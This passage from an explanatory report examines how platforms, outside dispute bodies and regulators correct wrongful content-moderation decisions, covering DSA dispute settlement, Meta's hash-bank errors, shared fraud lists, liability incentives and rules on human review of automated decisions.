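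The argument has some basis. The Network itself accepts that it can't review a ban for spreading malware, breaking into other people's accounts or using many accounts to inflate a post's popularity, if the platform didn't act on any of the content. But platforms apply the same label to users banned after a series of strikes, each for a particular post. The Network argues that these users are entitled to a review of each of those posts. That seems right, since otherwise a platform could avoid outside review of wrongful removals by repeating them until they led to a ban.

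Impersonation is a more borderline case. A person commits it by choosing a name and profile picture, which are information, but the platform has to judge what the person intended. The standard replies don't help a reviewer decide, because they don't identify the content or the evidence.

Platforms have also refused disputes because the penalty had ended. In an example from the Network's paper, a user posted about a candidate on 25 November, six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, when it was of little use to the user or the candidate because the election was over. When the user complained to a dispute body, the platform replied that there was no longer a dispute.

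Some platforms make the same argument about Instagram stories and other posts that disappear after a day. A review can't bring back the audience for an expired story, but the strike on the account may last much longer. If expiry ended the right to a review, a platform could also avoid scrutiny by replacing long suspensions with many short ones.

Privacy is the platforms' other main objection. To judge a comment, a reviewer may need the video it refers to and the comments before it, which contain other people's personal data. The platforms say they aren't sure EU data protection law allows them to share this material. In the Appeals Centre's first reporting period, from November 2024 to August 2025, YouTube supplied no content, and the Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. A YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to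 *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first material, so the privacy problem was at least partly solvable. YouTube still maintains that the DSA does not cover comments.

A platform that withholds material risks little. It loses the case, but the ruling is not binding and contains no reasoned finding that the platform misapplied its rules. The platform can also object, with some justification, that the body ruled without seeing the post.

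Making default decisions binding would give platforms a much stronger reason to cooperate, but it could force them to restore the accounts of scammers and violent users without anyone having reviewed their cases. Charging platforms a fee for each item they fail to send would avoid this. The certified bodies, platforms and regulators are discussing a milder solution, a standard list of what platforms should send for each kind of case.

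### How often platforms carry out the decisions

The Appeals Centre can't say how many of its decisions platforms have carried out, because platforms don't consistently tell it. TikTok did tell the Centre that it had carried out a decision to restore a Romanian user's content and remove the strike against their account. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. Both nipples in the image were blurred, as Meta's rules require.

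The results for the three campaign groups were much worse. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes and knows of only "a handful" that they implemented. In the other cases, the platform rejected the decision or didn't reply. Several of the racist posts about the football match also stayed on Instagram.

User Rights keeps better records. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that the platform's final action matched User Rights' recommendation in 64.9% of cases. The rate was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they are reporting their own employer's results.

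That measure also counts cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change, so a body that upheld every decision would score 100%. A second measure counts how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform gave in early or because it carried out a ruling in their favour. This happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms. Someone in Germany with a dispute against Meta was therefore very likely to get nothing, even if User Rights ruled for them.

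*Rights without reach* (2025), by the German campaign group HateAid, tested the system from the side of people who report abuse. Lawyers selected 301 posts that were very likely illegal, and HateAid reported them to five platforms. It took 50 disputes to four certified bodies. Only two of the disputes went to the Appeals Centre, because the Centre doesn't judge illegality. The platform removed the post in 34% of the 50 disputes. Some bodies never reached a decision, and platforms failed to carry out 35% of the decisions that HateAid received.

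After every available step, 57% of the posts were gone. HateAid says its sample isn't representative, and it relied on its own lawyers' view of what was illegal. A court might have disagreed with some of their assessments, but 57% would be a good result only if it disagreed with a great many.

*The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) argues that non-binding decisions are still important because they make platforms reconsider and reveal recurring mistakes. Companies differ greatly in how often they reconsider, as the figures for TikTok and Meta show. A decision can help reveal recurring mistakes even if the platform doesn't comply with it, but only if it rules on the merits, which a default decision doesn't do.

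### User Rights, RTR and the smaller bodies

User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of them because the dispute was outside Article 21. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those that included a substantive legal review. As at the Appeals Centre, the overall rate is higher because it includes cases decided on the basis of missing information. Among disputes over restricted content for which User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% this way, nearly always for the user.

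User Rights' rate for examined cases is still higher than the Centre's 59%. This doesn't mean User Rights is more lenient, since it handles a different mix of platforms and also considers whether content breaks the law. It publishes anonymised decisions, so outsiders can at least check its reasoning. The Centre has promised to explain its decisions in more detail.

User Rights first passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision, and 35.8% of completed cases ended this way without a ruling. The share was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. The platform had usually already rejected the user's complaint, so a reversal suggests that its internal review missed something. But the platform might also have restored a harmless post just to avoid spending more time on the case, as some merchants concede small chargebacks.

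Austria's body, which is part of the media and telecoms regulator RTR, works more like a mediator. It sends the user's request to the platform, passes the reply back and writes a non-binding decision only if they still disagree. RTR's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), lists 1,004 applications. Of those within the body's remit, 65.7% concerned suspended or closed accounts. Cases took 43 days on average, counting only those involving platforms that the body could contact.

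RTR gives no overturn rate. Its experience with companies varied widely. It reports good cooperation with Google, TikTok and the dating apps Hinge and Tinder. The owner of Hinge and Tinder also says promptly whether it will carry out a decision. Meta was the subject of about 44% of the applications, but when RTR published its report in January 2026, it still had no way to work with Meta on individual cases.

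In a German document, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2512040016*, HateAid writes that User Rights showed quick decisions were possible, while ADROIT and RTR left proceedings open for months. Some of the delay may come from platforms that won't discuss a case, since the body can then do little to speed it up.

Some of RTR's cases are plain mistakes. One platform removed a picture of a man on a bicycle showing his lower leg to the camera, citing nudity. Another removed a journalist's photograph of destroyed houses in a war zone, citing excessive violence. RTR suspects that the software sometimes reacts to certain signal words and ignores the context.

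In other disputes, the platform told RTR that the penalty was right but the stated reason was wrong. For example, it had suspended an account for spam or impersonation when the real problem was hate speech. A user who contested a charge of spam had no chance to answer one of hate speech, yet the penalty can still be upheld, and the platform may count the case as correct in its accuracy figures.

The other bodies are smaller or publish less. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia concluded 165 proceedings, and platforms conceded 16 of them early. The Hub complains that some platforms send brief, standardised replies. Hungary's body works only in Hungarian and most often recommended restoring the content or account. It rejected cases in which hackers had caused a suspension, because it saw no decision that a user could challenge under Article 21. Its interface with the platform that dominated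 its caseload had technical problems throughout 2025.

### The Oversight Board and India's committees

Unlike the certified bodies, Meta's Oversight Board selects a small number of cases that raise difficult or important questions, often spends months on each and publishes long explanations. Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the Board's wider recommendations are only advice. Users anywhere can ask for a review, but the Board doesn't have to take their case.

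The rate at which the Board overturns Meta therefore does not show how often Meta is wrong. Meta's lawyers and policy staff also re-examine posts the Board is considering, and the company has often admitted a mistake and restored the post before the Board ruled. These concessions resemble the early settlements at User Rights, where platforms also reviewed a decision more carefully after an outsider asked about it than they had when the user appealed.

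The range of cases the Board reviews is also limited. It took up its first account ban as it entered its sixth year, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Account holders in the EU can go to a certified body, such as the Appeals Centre, without waiting for Meta to refer a case. However, the Appeals Centre rarely receives the posts behind a ban, while the Board did receive them for the ban it reviewed.

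India gives outside reviewers more power. Under its 2021 rules for online intermediaries, as amended in 2022, a user can appeal a decision by a platform's grievance officer online to a Grievance Appellate Committee within 30 days. The committee should try to decide within another 30 days, and the platform must comply with its order. As under the DSA, users can appeal decisions to leave posts up as well as decisions to remove them.

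India's central government appoints the members of these committees. A European regulator decides which bodies may hear disputes, but it doesn't choose the person who judges a post, and the user can pick another body. A user in India whose post criticised the government may have to appeal to people that government appointed, and the platform has to obey if they order it to keep the post down.

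## Whether correcting one decision corrects the others

A ruling for the user, from either the platform or an outside body, normally settles only that case. If the knife restorer in Lyon wins, the platform has to restore his video, remove the strike and undo any other consequences, such as limits on his account or action against linked accounts. It also has to correct whatever caused the mistake, or the software will probably flag his next video and other people's videos of knives for the same reason.

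Appeals mainly get posts restored. Correcting the cause of the error would mostly help people who never complained, and the person who appealed usually can't tell whether that was done.

Removing one post can lead to several penalties. In January 2022, Meta removed a news page's post about the Taliban, a decision the Oversight Board later overturned. The page received one standard strike and one severe strike, and its administrator could no longer broadcast live, use advertising products or join Messenger rooms. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer rejected the administrator's appeal. Meta then put the post in a queue meant for finding false positives, but according to the Oversight Board, it received no additional review there. Restoring the post alone would have left the strikes and restrictions in place.

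### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment during widespread protests after a police killing. The cartoon imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks, which store pictures and videos for software to recognise. This bank was for material linked to criminal organisations. The comment had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

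The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule, on violence and incitement. When the Board selected the case, Meta decided on a second review that the cartoon broke neither rule and restored it about a month after the removal. Meta admitted that a human reviewer had put the image in the bank by mistake.

Meta had also removed identical images posted by other people. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). A reversal rate usually combines many different decisions, but these appeals all concerned the same picture, so the result is strong evidence that the decision to remove it was wrong.

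Five appeals failed even though the picture was the same, and the Colombian user's was presumably one of them. That failure is probably why the error was discovered, because a user who wins an appeal to Meta has no reason to go to the Board. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank for much longer.

Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If these users appealed about as often as Facebook and Instagram users in the EU did in late 2025, there were about 3,000 removals, but that is only a rough guess. After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals, along with the strikes and account limits that came with them.

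### How matching copies a mistake

When reviewers add an image to a bank, software converts it into a string of data called a hash. The system then looks for the same image elsewhere on the platform. Depending on the bank's settings, it deletes the matches, covers them with a warning or leaves them alone. It can check new uploads or search old posts, which is how Meta found a comment from 2020. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), in its comments to the Board, inferred that this bank held previously identified content and did not detect new examples.

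The software correctly matched the cartoon to a picture that Meta's staff had marked for removal, without assessing the cartoon itself. A test of its image matching would therefore have shown no error.

Meta did have a safeguard against bad entries, since two reviewers must agree before an image goes into a bank of this type. If each reviewer wrongly condemned 5% of harmless images and their mistakes were independent, only one harmless image in 400 would enter the bank. But an image that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other for the same reason. Once it is in the bank, people may never review later copies unless someone appeals.

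A successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank. Meta had an alarm for banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted the engineering team around the time of the removal. A month later, Meta still hadn't reviewed the image. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people who decide if content breaks the rules, and Meta didn't indicate when it would have dealt with the alert.

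Matching also ignores what a user writes about an image. The Oversight Board reports that after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, Meta's experts decided to remove one user's video of it and added the video to a bank. The system then automatically removed two other posts containing the same video. Footage of an attack can be propaganda in one post and news in another, so a correct decision about one post may be wrong for another. The same is true of a decision to restore a post. When the Board overturns a removal, Meta has to consider doing the same for "identical content with parallel context", which requires someone to look at the context.

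### What Meta changed afterwards

*Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page Meta last updated in June 2023, describes the company's first changes. Meta expected more of the teams that run its banks to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals, provided enough of the appeals succeed. If reviewers find the content harmless, they remove it from the bank and add it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents Meta's systems from removing it again. Some established banks already flagged items with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta said it couldn't introduce a uniform solution because no single team ran all the banks.

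By the end of 2024, Meta had also introduced "spike" detection. When a banked item seems to match a large volume of harmless content, the system pauses further action, and staff are expected to review the item within 36 hours. A year later, Meta reported that it permanently stops enforcement based on that item if staff miss the target. Delay hurt users in the cartoon case because the image stayed in the bank, but under the new rule it may leave harmful material online.

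These changes should greatly reduce the number of future copies that Meta wrongly removes. It is less clear whether Meta restores posts it has already removed. In its 2024 update, Meta was still working on guidance for restoring them, and in its 2025 update it mentioned taking the item out of the bank but not restoring those posts. The Board had asked for a target time for restoring content and a year of data on Meta's progress towards it. Meta gave the Board its new procedures confidentially and declared the recommendation complete, without mentioning any such data.

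Meta also refused to publish how often harmless content ends up in its banks. It argued that a later step in its system may correct an earlier error, so figures for the banks alone would mislead people. Later steps can correct such errors, but in the cartoon case they failed too.

The Oversight Board's *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups* (2025) recommended a similar alarm for symbols. One post in that case showed a kolovrat, a type of swastika used by neo-Nazis but also by some pagans with no apparent extremist intent. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that its existing alarm already covers symbols in its banks.

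That helps when many people share the same picture of a symbol. But people can draw or photograph a kolovrat in many ways, and those pictures won't all match. If Meta interprets the symbol too strictly, the mistakes may be spread over thousands of images, none of which attracts enough appeals to alert Meta. To correct them, Meta would have to change its rule or the guidance it gives reviewers.

### Lists shared between companies

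A mistake is harder to correct once other companies have acted on it. Mastercard runs MATCH, a list of merchants whose acquirers, the banks that process their card payments, have dropped them. Mastercard (2025) presents it as a safeguard against fraud, such as by criminals posing as legitimate merchants. According to the payments website Tagada, acquirers must add merchants they drop for cause and check the list before accepting new ones. A listing shuts a merchant out of most ordinary card processing for up to five years. Excessive chargebacks are one of the most common reasons for a listing, so wrong decisions in individual disputes can together put a merchant on the list.

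A merchant can't remove itself from the list. The acquirer that listed it has to request early removal, even though the merchant is no longer its customer and the request may mean admitting a mistake. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes a merchant in a public controversy whose acquirer listed it for fraud that had not occurred. The acquirer eventually withdrew the listing and acknowledged that it had dropped the merchant only to protect its own reputation. A withdrawal helps with future applications because acquirers check the same list, but an acquirer that has already rejected the merchant may never check again.

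In the UK, banks, insurers, telecoms companies and others record suspected fraud in a database run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation. Its fraud markers can last up to six years. Suppose a bank files a marker against a student because stolen money passed through her account, and other banks then refuse to serve her. She first has to complain to the bank that filed it. If that bank refuses to remove the marker, she can ask Cifas to review the case and can also complain about the bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service. She can therefore get a review from someone other than the company that accused her, which MATCH doesn't seem to offer merchants. Once the marker is removed, new searches won't show it, but the banks that turned her down don't automatically reconsider.

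Technology companies share information about suspected child sexual exploitation through Lantern, a program that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched in 2023. The information can be a username, an email address or the hash of an image. Companies are supposed to treat it as a clue and investigate under their own rules, which should stop many mistakes from spreading from one company to another.

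Suppose, however, that one company makes the kind of mistake that users reported in Meta's ban wave and shares the banned person's email address as a signal to other companies. Two of them then close the person's accounts after a hurried check. The person may not know that the three bans have the same cause. Winning an appeal at one of those two companies wouldn't by itself correct the signal. Even if the first company withdrew it, the person would get the other accounts back only if those companies reopened their own decisions.

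The operators of such lists could record which companies acted on each entry and require them to review their decisions if the entry is withdrawn. That record would contain sensitive information, so the operators would have to limit who could see it and for how long.

### Learning from successful appeals

A platform can also use appeals to improve its software. Meta said in its response to the cartoon case that it often measures a bank's precision through user feedback. By the end of 2025, it had built a dashboard that shows past overturn rates, among other trends. But software trained on appeals has the same bias as reversal rates, because the data exclude mistakes that nobody contested.

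Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts by professional creators and 10,000 by casual users. In each group, its software rates 8,000 removals as high confidence, of which 200 are wrong, and 2,000 as lower confidence, of which 800 are wrong. Creators appeal 40% of wrongful removals and casual users appeal 4%. Reviewers decide every appeal correctly. When the platform retrains its software, it counts every removal that was not overturned on appeal as correct.

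For the removals about which the software was less sure, the training data look like this:

| | Creators | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 800 | 800 |
| Successful appeals | 320 | 32 |
| Error rate in the training data | 16% | 1.6% |
| True error rate | 40% | 40% |

If the new software stops removing any type of post with an apparent error rate above 10%, it will leave up the creators' doubtful posts and keep removing those of the casual users. In the next 20,000 cases of the same kind, wrongful removals fall from 1,000 to 200 for creators but stay at 1,000 for casual users. Total mistakes fall by 40%, from 2,000 to 1,200. Successful appeals fall by 73%, from 440 to 120, so the platform will think its software has improved far more than it has.

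Training only on appealed cases would create a different problem, because the software would learn to be too lenient. If 4% of rightly sanctioned creators appeal, they will file 48 appeals, alongside the 320 from innocent creators. About 87% of the doubtful removals in the data would then look wrong, when the true share is 40%.

The platform could correct for this by giving more weight to successful appeals from groups that rarely appeal. In the example, counting each one from a casual user as 25 mistakes and each one from a creator as 2.5 gives the right total of 800 for both groups. But the platform would need a random audit to find out how often wrongly sanctioned people appeal.

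In an earlier case about posts showing breast cancer symptoms, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta continuously check a representative sample of automated removals to reverse mistakes and learn from them. In an undated assessment, the Board classed this recommendation as one that Meta said it had implemented or already followed, but had not published information to demonstrate.

### An alarm rule for repeated mistakes

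The cartoon case suggests a simple rule. If at least five of the first ten appeals about a banked image succeed, the platform stops removing copies until someone has reviewed the image again. If appeal reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful removals, this rule would catch more than 99.9% of wrongly banked images that receive ten appeals. If they mistakenly reverse 5% of correct removals, it would wrongly pause removals for about one in 16,000 correctly banked images that receive ten appeals. These figures again assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

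The share of appeals that succeed matters as well as the number. A widely shared terrorist video might attract 1,000 appeals, of which reviewers would mistakenly grant about 50. A rule that counted only successful appeals would pause the removal of a video that the platform had rightly banned.

If the new review finds the image harmless, the platform should remove it from the bank, restore every copy and cancel the penalties, even for users who never appealed. A platform that logs its matches can identify them all, just as Valve could find every player affected by its faulty update.

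The rule would have stopped many of the cartoon removals only if they had happened gradually. If 7% of users appeal, it takes about 140 removals to produce ten appeals. A bank that searches old posts could remove thousands of copies in one sweep before anyone decides the first appeal. Meta's spike detection can react sooner because it doesn't have to wait for appeals. The rule would also miss an image with only 50 copies, which would produce three or four appeals, and it would be slow to help groups who rarely complain. A platform would also need to check some entries at random.

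Pausing removals causes harm when the original decision was right. If people upload a terrorist video 1,000 times a day, a 36-hour pause lets through 1,500 copies. For child abuse images, even a short pause would be unacceptable. The platform could keep removing the copies but hold back strikes and bans until a reviewer has checked the image.

People might also try to trigger the alarm on purpose. Mass appeals would achieve little if reviewers kept rejecting them. A system that reacts to the number of matches is easier to exploit, because a group could flood the platform with copies of a banned video until removals paused. Under Meta's current rule, a late review would then end enforcement on that video permanently. Keeping the exact thresholds secret makes this attack harder, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the thresholds are sensible.

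The ignore bank can also repeat mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly adds a violating image to it, the system may leave every copy online, and the people who post the copies have no reason to appeal. The alarm would also have to count reports from other users to catch these errors.

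## Who answers for a wrong decision

Getting an account back doesn't return the sales its owner missed while it was closed. The rules usually assign that loss to one party before anyone knows who was right.

US law protects cardholders best. A consumer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if she tells the bank within two business days and $500 if she takes longer, though she can lose more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days. If she denies making a payment, the bank has to prove that she authorised it. The bank can often recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, so an honest merchant may have neither the goods nor the money for months.

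Marketplaces write their own rules on who pays for a wrong decision. Under China's refund-only policies, sellers paid for the platforms' mistakes, although Taobao later compensated some merchants who appealed. Amazon has taken on a small part of the risk. Since 2021, it has paid valid claims under $1,000 for damage or injury from defective products without charging the seller.

When a platform wrongly removes a post or an account, the user normally bears the whole loss. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation, but only for damage caused by a breach of the Act, and an honest mistake isn't necessarily a breach. The user has to show that the platform neglected a duty, for example by handling a complaint carelessly, and prove the resulting loss. The knife restorer in Lyon would probably spend far more on a lawyer than he lost in views.

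| Wrong decision | Who bears the loss at first | How they can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| A bank grants a false card dispute | Usually the merchant | Representment, then arbitration |
| A bank rejects a valid card dispute | The cardholder | Another review, a regulator or a court |
| A marketplace grants a false claim | Usually the seller | An appeal to the marketplace |
| A platform removes an innocent post or account | The user | Restoration, but rarely money |

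### Whether liability makes decisions more accurate

A company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to make fewer of them. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares American and British banks. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund her or show that she was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, perhaps because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

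A later change in card rules offers better evidence. In October 2015, US card networks began making the bank or the shop pay for counterfeit fraud, depending on which had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded. The chips reduced the fraud, but the new rule gave shops a reason to buy the terminals. The rule did not apply to online payments, where there is no chip to read and the merchant usually pays for fraud.

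Liability also affects how readily a platform bans people. Let c be what a wrongful ban costs the platform and v what it costs the platform to leave a real offender alone. The platform minimises its own expected cost by banning an account whenever the probability of a violation is above:

c / (c + v)

Suppose a wrongful ban costs a shop owner €2,000 in sales but costs the platform only €20 in advertising income, while leaving a scammer alone costs the platform €200 in complaints and bad publicity. The platform then minimises its expected losses by banning anyone with more than a 9% chance of being a scammer. If the risk of a fine raises the cost of leaving a scammer alone to €2,000, the threshold falls to 1%. If the platform also had to repay the shop owner's €2,000, the threshold would rise to about 50%.

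The same figures determine whether human review is worth paying for. If 10% of proposed bans are wrong, and reviewing each one costs €5 and catches half of the mistakes, the platform spends €100 for each wrongful ban it prevents. It will pay that if preventing the ban saves it €2,020, but not if it saves only €20.

Making companies liable for only one kind of error can push the other kind onto people with less power. In 2018 the US Congress made websites liable for some content that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its US personals section, including ordinary dating adverts, because it didn't want to take the risk. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. Bank of America's fraud filter also shifted the cost of errors onto cardholders, and Visa's monitoring ratio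 shifted it onto merchants.

Meta now faces more pressure over the scams it misses. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, states that millions of scam advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta faces no comparable fine for each small business it bans by mistake, so it could reduce its legal risk by banning more advertisers on weaker evidence. A duty to compensate innocent advertisers would make that less attractive.

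If each wrongful ban of a shop cost a platform thousands of euros in compensation, the platform might turn away new shops or charge them more. A fixed payment for each week of a wrongful suspension would limit this risk, though it would undercompensate the people who lost most.

### The Commission's case on Meta's appeals

An innocent user needs a way to show that the platform is wrong. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, because their appeals did not allow explanations or evidence. This finding is preliminary, and Meta can respond to the Commission's case before any final decision.

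Meta replied, in a statement reproduced by SpaceDaily, "We disagree with any suggestion that we have breached the DSA." It said it had already changed its appeals process for the EU and was confident the process met the law's requirements. BEUC (2025), which represents European consumer groups, wanted enforcement strong enough to deter platforms.

The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. People who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) adds that the option to report illegal content will be two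 clicks away, down from between 11 and 20.

The text box should help in cases like the knife video. The man in Lyon could explain that he repairs knives and attach a customer's invoice. A banned user could attach documents to prove that a page is theirs, which would address one of the gaps the Commission had criticised. Whether this changes the outcome depends on who reads the material. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly, "Meta Makes Superficial Improvements") that Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship in Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and how far software will be involved. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

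The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but it currently has none open on Meta's moderation or appeals.

The published commitments also cover only future appeals and don't require Meta to reopen the cases of users who lost while they had no way to submit evidence. By contrast, when US regulators found that Goldman Sachs had mishandled card disputes, they made the bank write to customers whose cases it might have got wrong.

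### What counts as human review

A platform can put a person's name on a decision that software has effectively made. The main European rule against this is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law permits or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

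Article 22 protects individuals, so a merchant trading through a company can't use it to contest a chargeback. It is also unclear how much harm a moderation decision must do to count as significant. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X, which had made the account of the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić harder to find. The court gave weight to the fact that he used the account for his work. Someone who loses one holiday video would have a much weaker claim.

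The best-known rulings on human review concern Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts the company closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on its risk team had looked into the software's alerts and made the decisions themselves. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was more than symbolic. Uber had said little about the employees' qualifications and had not heard the drivers in person before closing their accounts.

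The court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which used software to estimate how likely drivers were to commit fraud and to build profiles of their earnings. Ola had to explain how these scores worked and how they affected the rides it offered drivers. Both companies objected that such explanations would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to give drivers no explanation. Later in 2023, another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had not given two of the drivers all the information it owed them.

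In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for similar conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Software temporarily closed drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently closed them if the ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice but appealed the fine, and no court has made a final ruling.

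Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the fine is the second largest under EU privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to involve people in such decisions. The money goes to the Dutch state, so the 171 French drivers whose complaints started the investigation would have to claim damages separately.

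The regulator didn't have to establish how many of the deactivations were wrong, because Article 22 regulates how a company decides. A company that lets software close a driver's account breaches the article even if the driver did commit fraud. This kind of rule is easier to enforce than a duty to be accurate, but a company can satisfy it with a reviewer who makes as many mistakes as the software.

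Adding a person at the end of the process may also come too late to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. By the same reasoning, a bank may still fall under Article 22 if the employee who decides disputes almost always follows a program's advice.

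California's privacy regulator gives a fuller definition in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. The human must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An inspector can verify the authority from job descriptions, but will find it harder to tell whether the person did the analysis.

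An inspector can test whether reviewers examine cases by adding some with known answers to their queue. Suppose reviewers confirm 99% of the bans that software proposes. The software may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving everything. The inspector adds 200 bans known to be wrong. If the reviewers catch 180, they are examining the cases, but if they catch only ten, their review makes very little difference to the people whose cases they handle.

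### The Platform Work Directive

Roughly 43 million people in the EU find work through apps, and the EU's Platform Work Directive gives them more protection than Article 22 when an app suspends or closes their accounts. It requires a human to make these decisions, with no exception for contracts or consent. The people who oversee the software must have training and the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. This protection matters because a manager may see a reviewer who reverses many decisions as slow or difficult.

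A worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to give a substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the software or no longer using it. Under the DSA, someone who wins an internal complaint has no comparable right to have the cause of the mistake corrected.

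Most governments missed the deadline for putting these rules into national law. On 1 December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws. After the deadline the next day, Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (roughly, "Only Four Countries Met the Deadline to Protect Food Couriers, Taxi Drivers and Parcel Carriers"), listed four, with Lithuania added. Their two articles give this picture:

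| Position in early December 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Met the deadline | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Had carried out parts of the directive | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Sweden |
| Already had laws giving platform workers an employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| Was drafting a law but had said it would be late | France |
| Had published no draft | Eight countries, including Denmark and Germany |

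About ten other governments had finished consultations or published plans. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million last year for adopting a whistleblower directive late.

The delay leaves workers with less protection. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet use this one against a delivery app. The courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, but not on the directive's two-week deadline for a reply.

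Subcontracting could weaken the rules even where they are in force. If a platform blocks a subcontractor's courier, the subcontractor may say it didn't make the decision, and the platform may say it isn't the employer. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has asked the government for a draft law and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour in the industry.

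### Payments, bans and deactivations in US law

Under US law, a bank that mishandles a debit card error can owe the customer damages, and up to three times her losses if it had no reasonable basis for believing that her account was free of errors. But a social media company usually owes nothing to a user it wrongly bans.

The main reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and it separately protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. Courts have also applied this immunity to bans. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court dismissed a writer's claim that Twitter had broken its contract with her by permanently suspending her account, without having to decide whether Twitter had applied its rules correctly.

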